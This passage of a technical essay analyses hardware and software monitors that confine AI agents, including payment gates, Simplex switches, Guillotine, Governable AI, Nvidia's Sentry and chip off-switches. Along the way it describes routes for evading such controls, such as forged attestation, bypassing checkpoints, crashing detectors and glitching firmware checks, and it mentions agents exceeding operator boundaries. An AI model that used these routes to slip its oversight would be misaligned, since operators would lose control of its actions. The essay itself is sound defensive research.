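Intel said the interposer attacks fall outside what its memory encryption was meant to prevent, and that it would not issue the usual vulnerability identifier. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) similarly states that the company plans no mitigations, because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks.

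For many uses this is a reasonable answer. If the operator keeps the limiter's server in her own locked room and the adversary is an AI agent running on it, the agent would need a human accomplice to insert a circuit board. An agent that can make payments could try to hire one. *TEE Anchor* makes the related point that machines in a guarded data centre resist these attacks better.

A locked room is not enough if the operator accepts attestation from any genuine chip, because an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at leisure and use it in software anywhere. The agent would then need only that key and a network connection to present a fake gate. The operator has to check that a report comes from a particular machine she knows is in a safe place. Intel similarly says that platform owners can show which machines they control through the certificates they hold. Chuang and colleagues report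 that several projects are adopting lists of approved processors or checks of a machine's location.

The reply fails when the adversary has the machine. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server at home, and rely on attestation because the owner can't be trusted. Chuang and colleagues broke the protection of several such systems. The leased AI model that the Future of Life Institute demonstrated has the same weakness, since its usage meter and off-switch run on a computer the borrower keeps.

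Governments might one day rely on a developer's own AI chips to report how much computing the developer has used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such chips would have to resist physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Today's server protections have failed against equipment that costs less than €50.

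## Which parts belong in hardware

The payment gate can only watch requests and refuse some of them, however well hardware protects it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. His monitor observes each step a program is about to take and terminates the program if the step would break the rule. Reference monitors, firewalls and most other enforcement mechanisms in operating systems and hardware work this way.

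### What a monitor can enforce

Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done and sees its next step. It has no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead. A rule it can enforce therefore has to meet three conditions:

1. The rule judges each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can make up for it.
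3. A run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule that meets all three a safety property. Informally, it requires that nothing bad ever happens. The limit of 100 payments is a safety property because the 101st payment immediately and permanently breaks it. A rule that every approved payment must eventually arrive is not a safety property, because a missing payment could always still arrive. Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can keep the seller from doing anything else before serving the customer, but the seller can still do nothing.

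A ban on leaking secrets fails the first condition. Suppose the agent knows a confidential figure and could hint at it through the amounts it pays. Whether a payment of $41.07 reveals the figure depends on what the agent would have paid if the figure had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a fixed list of amounts.

Some safety properties are unenforceable too. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule by terminating the program, because the clock keeps running. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives a general criterion, which distinguishes actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A rule is enforceable only if every violation happens at an action the monitor can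 prevent.

The limiter could have both enforceable and unenforceable rules. "No new payment after the operator sets the stop flag" is enforceable because the gate can refuse any payment that follows, even though it can only observe the flag being set. "The bank must confirm every payment within 10 seconds" is unenforceable because the rule is broken only when the time runs out, which the gate can't prevent.

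A mechanism that has to make something happen needs more than the power to halt execution. GAROTA's guarantee that the alarm code will eventually run after a trigger, for example, is not a safety property. The circuit can provide this guarantee because it controls what the processor runs next. Basin and colleagues mention later theoretical models in which a monitor can also insert its own actions.

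### Numbers and meanings

Hardware can check whether an address lies in a permitted range, whether a count is below 100, whether a timer has run out, and whether a signature matches a key. It can't check whether a payment is fraudulent, because a transfer of $40 to Acme consists of the same bytes whether Acme delivered the goods or made up the invoice.

Even counting payments requires a definition of a payment. Schneider warns that the designer of a rule against sending messages after reading a file must find every way a program can send a message, including obscure ones. Similarly, a gate that counts only bank transfers would miss it if the AI agent bought a gift card or accepted a subscription that renews every month.

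Signed approvals avoid part of this problem by leaving the judgement to a person. The gate can verify that someone approved this exact payment, but not that the approver was right.

### A test for each part

Four questions help to decide where each part of a safety mechanism should go:

- Can the component that the mechanism restrains write to this part?
- Would losing the part remove the guarantee?
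- Is the part simple enough to verify?
- How often does it have to change?

A part needs hardware protection if the guarantee depends on it and the restrained component could alter it. Schneider treats isolating the monitor from the program as a precondition, since a program that can write to the monitor's variables can subvert it. How much of the part to build in hardware depends on how complex it is and how often it changes. A simple part that never changes can be a circuit. A part that changes every week should stay in software, because a flaw in a circuit may last as long as the chip. In that case, the hardware should hold only a small value that exposes tampering with the software. If the guarantee depends on a part that nobody can verify, the designer needs a simpler check or a weaker guarantee.

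The table applies the test to the limiter and a few parts that might be added to it, assuming the agent has taken over all software on its machine.

| Part | Can the agent alter it if unprotected? | Does its loss remove the guarantee? | Can someone verify it? | How often does it change? | Where it belongs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it stays at a few hundred lines | Rarely | Separate processor, or an enclave that holds the payment key |
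| Stop actuator | Yes, if software drives it | Yes, for the stop | Yes | Never | Circuit with its own wire |
| Counter | Yes | Yes | Yes | With every payment | Monotonic counter |
| Clock | Yes | Yes, for expiry times | Yes | Constantly | Timer that the agent's software can't set |
| Keys | Yes, and it can copy them | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Storage that only the gate can read |
| Rules | Yes | Yes | Each version, by reading it | Perhaps weekly | Ordinary storage, with a signature and a hardware version counter |
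| Log | Yes | No, but the evidence goes | Yes | With every request | Ordinary storage, with a digest of the newest entry in hardware |
| Sensors | Sometimes | Yes, for rules that use them | The device, but not the truth of its readings | Rarely | Wired directly to the gate |
| Learned detector | Yes | No, if it can only order a stop | No | Often | Software outside the agent's reach |

### The Simplex architecture

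The Simplex architecture lets a car use a learned controller that is too complex to verify, without making the car's safety depend on it. Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the design. An untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, operates the system until a simple, verified switch hands over to a safe controller. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

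*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasizes that the two controllers needn't do the same job. In a car, the learned controller might overtake and change lanes, while the safe one can only brake. The payment limiter is an easy case because its safe controller only has to refuse. A car needs room to stop, so the switch must act while the safe controller can still stop it in time.

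Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Ten times a second, the switch decides whether to leave the learned controller in charge until the next check. At worst, that controller accelerates at 3 m/s² in the meantime. The brakes take 0.4 seconds to respond and then slow the car at 5 m/s². The road ahead must be clear for the following distance:

| Stretch | Calculation | Distance |
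| --- | --- | --- |
| Until the next check | 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² | 2.0 m |
| Until the brakes respond, at 20.3 m/s | 20.3 × 0.4 | 8.1 m |
| Braking to a standstill | 20.3² ÷ (2 × 5) | 41.2 m |
| Total | | 51.3 m |

If an obstacle is 52 metres ahead, the learned controller may continue for another tenth of a second. At the next check the obstacle is about 50 metres away, so the condition fails and the safe controller brakes. Braking takes at most 49.3 metres, so the car stops before reaching the obstacle. A switch that only checked whether the car could stop by braking immediately would act too late. With 49 metres left and a stopping distance of 48, it would let the learned controller continue, and a tenth of a second later only 47 metres would remain.

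The calculation holds only if its assumptions are correct. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s², the switch would still act 50 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 12 metres per second.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, with a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They introduced faults by reversing the robot's steering commands, and the switch had to hand over to a verified path-following controller in time. They varied how far ahead the switch predicted the robot's movement.

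| Setting | Prediction | Largest deviation from the path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation with the same equations as the proof, 4,000 runs | 0.05 seconds | 0.98 m |
| Physical robot | 0.05 seconds | 11.44 m |
| Physical robot | 0.25 seconds | 2.31 m |
| Physical robot | 0.5 seconds | 1.11 m |
| Physical robot | 0.75 seconds | 0.68 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and delays in the motors. Predicting further ahead made up for this, but the researchers found how far by trial and error, so the original proof doesn't cover it. They suggest adding the missing effects to the proof. The check was fast enough for the 50-millisecond control period, taking 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst over 81,749 decisions.

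The switch then supervised a neural network that had learned from human driving, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path and needed about one brief intervention per run. This is weak evidence of how the switch would handle a learned controller that misbehaves badly, because this one mostly drove well.

The learned controller must also be unable to interfere with the switch. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small rover that ran the two in separate virtual machines on one board. The first virtual machine had the laser scanner, the safety monitor and the connection to the motors. The second had the neural network, the camera and internet access, and could only propose speeds. The monitor capped the speed at 1.5 and then 1 metre per second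 as the rover approached an obstacle. If the rover came closer still, it stopped and stayed stopped until a person acknowledged the stop.

When a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor limited them near the walls and the rover finished its course. However, the attacker changed only the speed commands and did not attack the hypervisor that kept the two virtual machines apart.

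### Triton and the path for changing rules

In December 2017, news emerged of malware at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to Nozomi Networks' *TRITON*, it had caused the plant's safety instrumented system to shut down. This system, the last automated defence against accidents such as explosions and fires, ran on dedicated controllers, in line with the test above, but the attackers targeted the means of reprogramming them.

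These controllers, from Schneider Electric's Triconex line, had a physical key switch. Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems* explains that they accept new programs only in PROGRAM mode, which someone has to select by hand with the key, and reject them in RUN mode. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that the key was in the program position during the attack and that, contrary to standard practice, the safety system was connected to the plant's operations network. In Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*, the manufacturer's staff say that an attacker would also need control of a workstation on the safety network. The malware then waited for instructions to read or change the controller's memory or control program.

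No software could have turned the key. But a key that stays in the program position permits every change from anyone who can reach the controller, for as long as nobody turns it back. Permission to change a safety mechanism should instead cover one change and then expire. For the limiter's rule file, an update could work like this:

1. The operator signs the new file, including its version number, on a device with no connection to the agent's machine.
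2. She presses a button on the gate's board. This opens the board to updates for two minutes, after which a hardware timer closes it.
3. The gate copies the file into its private memory and checks the signature. It also checks that the version number is higher than the one in its monotonic counter.
4. The gate saves the file, raises the counter to the new version and closes the board to further updates.

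The gate needs both the signature and the button. Attackers who controlled the workstation where the operator signs files could get a signature for their own rules. If the gate relied only on the button, it would accept any file that arrived during those two minutes.

A change that only tightens the rules could skip the button. Schneider points out that a monitor enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, so lowering the limit from 100 to 50 can't cause a 101st payment. The gate can easily check that 50 is less than 100. It is much harder to check whether rewritten conditions on payees are stricter than the old ones, so such changes should go through the full procedure.

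### A learned detector that can only stop

A language model that reads invoices for signs of fraud can make judgements that hardware can't, but nobody can verify it. One compromise is to let it order a stop without ever letting it grant permission:

allow = (count < 100) ∧ (stop flag clear) ∧ (rules met) ∧ (no alarm)

Schneider's result supports this arrangement. When several monitors work together, each step must satisfy all of them, and forbidding more runs never breaks a safety property. So even a hostile detector can't cause a 101st payment, and its developers can retrain it every week without anyone verifying the gate again. The argument fails if the detector's approval can replace another check, for instance if the gate skips the rule file for payees the detector rates as safe. The gate also shouldn't treat a missing response from the detector as approval, because the agent could then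 remove the check by crashing the detector.

The main objection is the harm false stops cause. Suppose 1 in 10,000 payments is fraudulent, and the detector catches 90% of those but raises an alarm on 1% of honest payments. It would raise about 111 false alarms for every fraud it catches. An agent making 100 honest payments would have a 37% chance of completing them without a false alarm. An operator who clears alarms all day may stop reading them or switch the detector off.

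False stops can also lead designers to weaken the protection. Nesti and colleagues kept their rover's side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor about two metres wide. Stopping is not always safe either, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue for giving learned outputs more influence. They start from a design in which a verified laser-based detector brings the car to a full stop whenever the neural network misses an obstacle, even one in the next lane. Their version uses the network's lane detection to decide how the car responds, including whether it keeps driving. The car brakes for obstacles in its own lane, releases the throttle for those in neighbouring lanes and ignores the rest.

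They prove that this preserves the original guarantee, which covers only faults in obstacle detection, as long as lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's output. They compare relying on lane detection to the usual assumption that the brakes work, and argue that a car that misreads its lane is in danger with or without the monitor.

When both functions fail, though, the paper's own formulas give a 62.5% risk of system failure if a fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each path, compared with 50% in the original design and 75% with no monitor. The two functions may well fail together, because they use the same sensor data and, in the system tested, belong to the same end-to-end model. In fog, for example, the network might miss an obstacle and misplace the lane, and the monitor would then disregard the obstacle even though its own laser had found it.

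The case for such permissions is weaker for the payment limiter, because most payments can wait. The designer can instead reduce the disruption from false alarms by having an alarm hold a single payment until a person approves it, and setting the stop flag only after repeated alarms.

A stop-only detector can still indirectly lead to more payments being allowed if people rely on it. If the operator raises the limit from 100 payments to 1,000 because the detector has worked well so far, protection against fraud in the extra 900 depends largely on a component that nobody has verified.

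## Hardware-backed monitors for AI systems

In 2026, AI agents went outside the boundaries their operators had set, and Nvidia cited such incidents as a reason for building a monitor on separate hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). Researchers have published other designs that keep the checks out of the agent's reach. The designs differ in how much they leave to software and in whom they trust. Most treat the AI system as the adversary and its operator as honest, but some controls proposed for AI chips must also resist the chip's owner.

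### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Many safety controls for AI agents run inside the agent's own program, where the agent may be able to replace or avoid them. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, put the decision in a separate program, which they call the kernel and which works as a reference monitor for the agent's actions. They require four properties:

1. The control runs in its own process, and the agent can't write to its code, settings or stored data.
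2. Every consequential action passes through the control first, because the agent has no other path.
3. If the control fails or doesn't answer, the action doesn't happen. If the control is missing at startup, the agent doesn't start.
4. Every permitted action leaves an entry in a log that outsiders can verify with the operator's key, which the control doesn't hold.

If the agent asks to pay Acme $40, the request goes through four checkpoints: in the web server, in the application, at the payment tool, and in the library that contacts the kernel. Any of them can block it. The kernel then compares the request with the operator's policy. If the policy allows the payment, the kernel issues a signed, single-use permission that expires, and an entry is added to the log.

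Dobrin and Chmiel consider the second property the main difference between their design and products such as Galileo Agent Control and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, in which the agent's own software has to call the check. But the property depends on how the operator sets up the system. If the agent finds a password that the payment service accepts directly, it can make a payment without passing a checkpoint. The design includes a background program that looks for actions that skipped the checkpoints, but it would find the payment only afterwards.

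Dobrin and Chmiel's design needs almost no special hardware. The operator can keep a signing key in a hardware token, but the kernel is an ordinary process. Dobrin and Chmiel assume that the machine the agent runs on is trustworthy, so their guarantee doesn't cover software compromise. They wrote the kernel in Rust, which makes it harder to break into by preventing many memory errors but doesn't protect it from a compromised operating system.

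Dobrin and Chmiel tested the kernel on their company's AI system, a deterministic "world model" that rewrites its own components. They ran the attacks on a replica of the production system.

| Test | Attempts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision function alone | 100 authorization round trips | No bypass |
| Clean virtual machine | 102 round trips | No bypass |
| Full application with the compiled kernel | 6,038 round trips, including 3,015 forgeries | No bypass |
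| Program built to escape | 1,000 self-modifications | All 704 attempts on the safety-critical core refused, 296 harmless changes allowed |
| Same program with the kill switch on | 300 self-modifications | All refused, including 91 harmless ones |

The first three rows add up to 6,240 round trips. None of the 704 attack attempts succeeded, but they all came from attack types that the developers thought of, and Dobrin and Chmiel say the result covers nothing outside that list. If the attempts had been a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would put the success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. Dobrin and Chmiel also assumed that the attacker couldn't read the operator's signing key, and they hadn't yet commissioned an outside team to attack the system.

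The paper also reports a narrow machine-checked proof. A model checker examined all 12 possible inputs to the function that decides whether the client may contact the kernel after earlier calls have failed. The proof doesn't cover the code that evaluates the policy, where a mistake could allow payment 101 and which has only been tested. A second proof shows that a request passes the gate only if the kernel allowed it and the connection worked, but it covers a model of the gate rather than its code.

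Testing also missed some errors. The developers first wrote the kernel in Python, then compared the Rust version with it on 1,000 requests, and the outputs were identical. After deployment, a daily comparison found nine differences that the sampled checks had missed.

### Governable AI

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, move the checks to another machine. A controller with its own TPM sits between the AI system and the actuators, such as a car's steering and brakes. The wires from the sensors and actuators end at the controller, so the AI can only send it requests. The adversary they have in mind has unlimited intelligence, wants the worst possible outcome and knows the full source code. They claim "provable safety" against it under three assumptions:

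- **H1:** The AI and the system it controls run on physically separate devices.
- **H2:** The AI can attack only through software and networks. Software attacks that target hardware count, but physical attacks don't.
- **H3:** People can write rules that, if fully enforced, keep the controlled system from threatening society.

A request to steer follows this path:

1. The AI asks for a steering angle of 40 degrees.
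2. A program on the controller, the rule enforcement module, looks up the largest angle that the rules allow at the car's present speed, say 10 degrees.
3. The module changes the request to 10 degrees and sends it to the steering motor. For other violations it may send nothing and return an error to the AI.

The controller checks digital signatures on the module and the rules before loading them. People sign both on offline terminals, with keys that never leave a chip in a USB device. The rules can require signatures from several people.

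The payment limiter could use the same arrangement, with the gate on the controller and the network connection behind it. But the module's decision depends only on the request, the rules and the current state, and making a decision changes nothing, so the module can't count payments by itself. A monotonic counter would have to supply the number of payments so far as part of the state, and something outside the module would have to increment it before each payment.

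#### What the proof establishes

The proof has three main steps. If the module's signature verifies, the module that the controller loaded is the one its developers signed. The same holds for the rules. The module applies the rules as specified, and by H3 the result is acceptable. In symbols, H3 assumes that rules *q* exist for which, whatever the command *c* and the state *s*,

rectify(*c*, *q*, *s*) ∈ Acceptable(*s*)

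Here rectify is the function that turns a command into a permitted one. The conclusion is the same formula with the loaded module in place of rectify. So the proof covers whether the controller has loaded the right files and relies on H3 for the safety of what those files do.

H1 keeps the AI off the controller at the start, but the AI still sends it messages, and a flaw in how the controller's software reads them could let the AI take over the controller. Wang and colleagues respond that the TPM protects the operating system, but a TPM can't show that correctly signed software is free of flaws. Their prototype runs Linux, and they suggest building the module from existing rule engines and cryptographic libraries. Together these contain far more code than the payment gate, which would need only a few hundred lines that someone could verify.

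Linux also controls which program may use the actuators. In the prototype, a small program in the Linux kernel lets only the rule module open the actuator's port. It identifies the port by its file name, so a process with administrator rights might reach the same port through a second device file with a different name. Bishop and Dilger found this weakness in path names.

Under H2, the proof should withstand software attacks on hardware, such as EntrySign or Rowhammer, but it can't rule them out because it doesn't model the processor or memory.

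H3 assumes the most. The rules must be correct and must receive the true state of the car, which a faulty sensor might misreport. They must also cover missing commands. If the AI sends nothing while the car approaches a wall, the rules must make the car brake, much as the Simplex architecture needs a safe controller that can take over. Wang and colleagues say that the quality of the rules is outside the paper's scope.

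The assumption of unlimited intelligence is also hard to reconcile with relying on cryptography. Wang and colleagues argue that even such an AI could forge a signature only by trying every key, which for a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years if everyone on Earth contributed a fast processor. But nobody has proved that no quicker method exists. People trust these signatures because no one has found one, which is weak reassurance against an adversary assumed to be far cleverer than people. Large quantum computers could probably break the signature types the paper names.

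#### The prototype

In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, had to find a route across grid maps with some impassable cells. Wang and colleagues generated ten random maps of each size and ran ten trials.

| Map | Model alone | Model with the rule module |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 3 | 90% reached the goal | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

Whenever the model chose an impassable cell, the module rejected the move and the model tried again. With enough tries, a program that moved at random would also reach the goal on maps this small. The experiment shows that the module catches mistakes, but the model wasn't trying to defeat it.

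Two other tests more closely resembled an attack. In one, the researchers altered the module or its rule file, and the controller refused to load it. In the other, a process labelled as a malicious AI tried to open the actuator's port, and Linux denied access. Both used simple attempts that the protections were built to stop, and neither tried to exploit a flaw in Linux.

### Guillotine

Governable AI protects the controlled system and leaves the AI's own computer largely unchanged. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a new kind of computer for running dangerous models. An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores with the software it supervises, and leaves traces in caches and other shared circuits. A model could measure these traces to learn how its confinement works and look for a way to escape.

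Guillotine therefore has two kinds of core. Model cores run only the model's software, and hypervisor cores run only the monitor. Each kind has its own memory, and no wires lead from the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. A hypervisor core can stop a model core, run it one instruction at a time, read and change its memory, clear its caches or cut its power.

The hypervisor cores also lock the model cores' memory settings so that the model can't add new machine code. This is meant to prevent the model from improving itself. If the model's software includes an interpreter, the model could still write and run new programs, because an interpreter treats the programs it runs as data.

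The model can reach networks, disks and even GPUs only through channels called ports:

1. The model writes its request into a region of memory that both kinds of core can use.
2. It sends an interrupt to a hypervisor core. A circuit limits how often it can do this, so that it can't swamp the monitor.
3. The hypervisor core examines the request. If the request seems reasonable, the core passes it to the device.
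4. The core puts the device's answer in the shared region and interrupts the model core.

The payment limiter's gate would run on a hypervisor core and count each payment at the third step. It would have to make a private copy of each request, then check and send that copy.

The path could be slow, because running a language model involves sending many commands to GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured an extra 12 microseconds per command in Nvidia's protected mode. At that rate, the 181 commands in their test would add about 2 milliseconds per token, excluding inspection time. Mickens and colleagues report no measurements, because Guillotine is a design presented at a workshop and they describe no prototype.

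#### Six levels of isolation

Guillotine can restrict a model in six steps.

| Level | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | The model works normally through monitored ports |
| Probation | The monitor restricts some inputs or outputs, or records more |
| Severed | All ports close, but the model's memory stays available for inspection |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the cables |
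| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so someone has to replace them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment |

The monitor's software can raise the model's isolation level but never lower it. Seven human administrators at a control console can raise it if three agree or lower it if five agree. If the model manipulated four of them, they still couldn't lower its isolation level, and the other three could raise it.

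The drawback is that any three administrators can shut the system down. The paper says the rule applies to any stricter level, so three administrators could apparently also order the building flooded. The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular signals, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them. An attacker who can interrupt the signals can therefore stop the model, but not release it.

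#### The detector in the trusted base

Guillotine relies on a detector to decide when a model is misbehaving, but doesn't specify how the detector works. The detector is part of the trusted computing base, so the guarantee fails if the detector misses an attack.

Mickens and colleagues want the monitor's software to have a formal proof like seL4's. Such a proof could show that an alarm always closes the ports, but not that the detectors always raise an alarm when they should. Some of the detectors they sketch examine the model's internal calculations, yet the paper opens by arguing that methods for interpreting these calculations are fragile. The adversary also produces the data that the detectors read, and might learn to make that data look harmless.

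This detector, like the payment limiter's stop-only detector, can only tighten the restrictions. The hypervisor core could enforce a payment limit without any detector, because the limit is a simple rule. The black box matters for harms that no simple rule describes, which are the ones Mickens and colleagues fear most.

### Nvidia's OpenShell and Sentry

Nvidia announced its Open Agent Safety Platform in September 2026. It has a software part, OpenShell, and a hardware-based part, Sentry.

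OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files, networks, programs and passwords. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* reports that OpenShell permits nothing by default, and the operator's policy then grants access to particular resources. OpenShell enforces its rules outside the agent, so nothing the agent says can change them. But OpenShell runs on the same computer as the agent, so an agent that took over the operating system could probably disable it.

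Sentry is meant for that case. It runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), a network device with its own processors. Nvidia says BlueField runs its security services in an execution domain separate from the host computer. In one of Nvidia's server designs, the device sits on the path between an agent and the AI model that directs it.

If the agent tries to pay Acme, the request has to pass two checks:

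1. OpenShell checks whether the policy lets this agent contact the payment service.
2. The request leaves the computer through the BlueField device. Sentry verifies the agent's identity and applies its own access rules, which cover data, tools and outside services, according to Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries*.
3. If both permit the request, it goes out. If Sentry finds a violation, it can block the request or cut the agent off.

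Sentry can also use AI models to look for unusual behaviour, as the German site Hardwareluxx explains in *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("Nvidia monitors Nvidia"). The second check would still work after a takeover of the host, provided that all traffic passes through the device and the host can't change the device's software. Sentry also has to be able to read the traffic. If the agent encrypts its requests with a key that Sentry lacks, Sentry can identify where the requests are sent but can't identify the recipient of a payment.

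#### "Within milliseconds"

Nvidia claims in a technical article (Nvidia, 2026) that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. Press reports attribute the figure to the company and give no independent measurement.

On its product page, Nvidia promises this speed in response to "detected threats", so the figure excludes the time needed to detect the threat. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 payments a second, detection takes 2 seconds and quarantine takes 5 milliseconds. About 2,005 payments go out before the agent stops, almost all of them during detection.

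A rule that Sentry applies before it forwards a request has no such delay. If Sentry could count payments and refuse the 101st, the speed of quarantine wouldn't matter. The sources describe rules about who may use which service, but it isn't clear whether an operator can also limit the number of uses. If operators can't, they could place a payment gate behind Sentry and have Sentry block every other route to the payment service.

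#### Availability and objections

OpenShell is open-source software that can be extended to Arm and Intel systems. Sentry needs supported hardware and is part of a reference design, a blueprint for building complete systems. The head of Scale AI said at the launch that his company was using the reference design, but a business partner's endorsement does not replace adversarial testing.

Hardwareluxx objects that nobody yet knows how reliably Sentry recognizes harmful behaviour, which depends on the operator's rules as well as the hardware. It also objects that Nvidia supplies both the computers that run the agents and the device that monitors them. Separate processors protect against a takeover of the host, but not against a mistake that Nvidia makes in both products. If the same people or keys can approve updates for both, an attacker with stolen credentials could defeat both.

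### When the chip's owner is the adversary

The operator of each of these systems wants the monitor to work. A government that limits how much computing a company may use to train an AI model can't assume this, and neither can an exporter whose chips may end up with a forbidden buyer. The owner of the chips may want to remove the monitor and has physical access to the hardware.

This brings physical attacks such as TEE.fail into scope. The owner can also keep a chip off any network, so that a stop command never reaches it. An owner with thousands of identical chips can destroy some of them to learn how to defeat the rest.

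*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design, called FlexHEG for short, in which each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data going to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. If someone opens the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys. The circuit can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many tiny fuses inside it.

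Suppose a developer has promised not to use more than a certain amount of computing to train a model.

1. The guarantee processor beside each chip counts the operations that the chip performs for the training run.
2. The guarantee processors exchange their counts over encrypted connections and add them up.
3. If the total is below the limit, they sign a statement to that effect.
4. An inspector checks the signature. She learns that the developer kept the promise, but not the exact total or how the model works.

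The guarantee processor can also enforce a limit by blocking the chip once the count exceeds it. The owner alone could set the rules, or a group of governments could set them jointly. To keep the rules current, the guarantee processor could require an update every three months, for example, and block the chip if none arrives. An owner who cuts the network connection could then keep using the chip only until the next update is due.

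#### How strong the enclosure must be

*Part II* of the same study (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes covert from overt adversaries. A covert adversary wants to cheat without anyone noticing, so an enclosure that reveals tampering may be enough if inspectors visit. An overt adversary doesn't care who notices, for instance because their government is about to leave a treaty, so the enclosure has to disable the chip before they can get around the guarantee processor.

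Such enclosures have some precedent. Petrie and Aarne found four products on sale with the highest rating under the FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older product from one of the manufacturers. It is unclear whether the four products would withstand an attack by a state, and they would have to be adapted to the shape and heat of AI chips.

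The guarantee processor could reach existing and future chips in four ways.

| Method | Advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build it into the chip or circuit board | Best access to data, hardest to remove | Needs the manufacturer's help and years of preparation |
| Add a separate part later | Works with existing chips | Easier to disconnect |
| Install new firmware on existing parts | Quick | Relies on the security the parts already have |
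| Run attested software on the host | Quickest | Can verify what the owner did, but can't stop him from running something else |

Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, before companies finished building the next large data centres. They estimated that building the guarantee processor into all leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started when the study appeared in April 2025, the transition would end between late 2028 and early 2033. Meeting the 2027 goal therefore depends on one of the other methods.

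FlexHEG's designers favour replacing the network card, which already handles traffic between chips in different servers and which some companies already supply themselves. Nvidia's Sentry sits in a similar position, but while it has to resist software on the host, a FlexHEG network card also has to resist physical tampering.

There is little evidence so far. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, which can help identify the kind of work the chip is doing. The prototype is still far from being a sealed device that enforces rules against a hostile state.

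### Off-switches inside the chip

A simpler control would make AI chips stop or slow down unless their permission to run is renewed. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences that unlock a chip for a set number of operations or memory transfers. Once the chip reaches that limit, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator gets another licence.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed doing this in firmware. According to the paper, existing chips could support it within a year if they can verify their firmware, reject older versions and store data securely. Nvidia's H100 appears to have all three features. However, one successful attack on the firmware check unlocks the whole chip. For example, briefly disturbing the supply voltage at the right moment can make some processors accept unsigned firmware.

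Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore spreads the check over thousands of small circuits in each chip, called security blocks. Each one controls a small but essential piece of the chip, such as a switch that routes data. A licence works as follows:

1. The security block generates a random nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the authorizer, perhaps a regulator.
2. The authorizer signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
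3. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance by a fixed amount.
4. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its piece of the chip.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. Unlike the payment counter, it doesn't have to survive a restart, because an allowance of zero gives the owner nothing.

The block also holds no secret, because it checks signatures with a public key built into the circuit. An attack like the theft of AMD's root seed would therefore gain nothing. Reusing an old licence fails because it contains the wrong nonce. Petrie estimates that after 36 trillion licences, a new 128-bit nonce would have a chance of about 10⁻²⁵ of matching an old one.

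Each security block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

#### Many blocks, one design

Petrie argues that using many blocks reverses the attacker's usual advantage of needing to find only one weak point, because the attacker must defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. If a voltage disturbance had a 99% chance of fooling each block, independently of the others, it would fool all 1,000 blocks only about 4 times in 100,000.

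That calculation doesn't apply to a mistake in the design. If every block has the same flaw in its signature check, one forged licence format opens all of them. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs in one chip, including some that don't rely on public-key cryptography or on random numbers.

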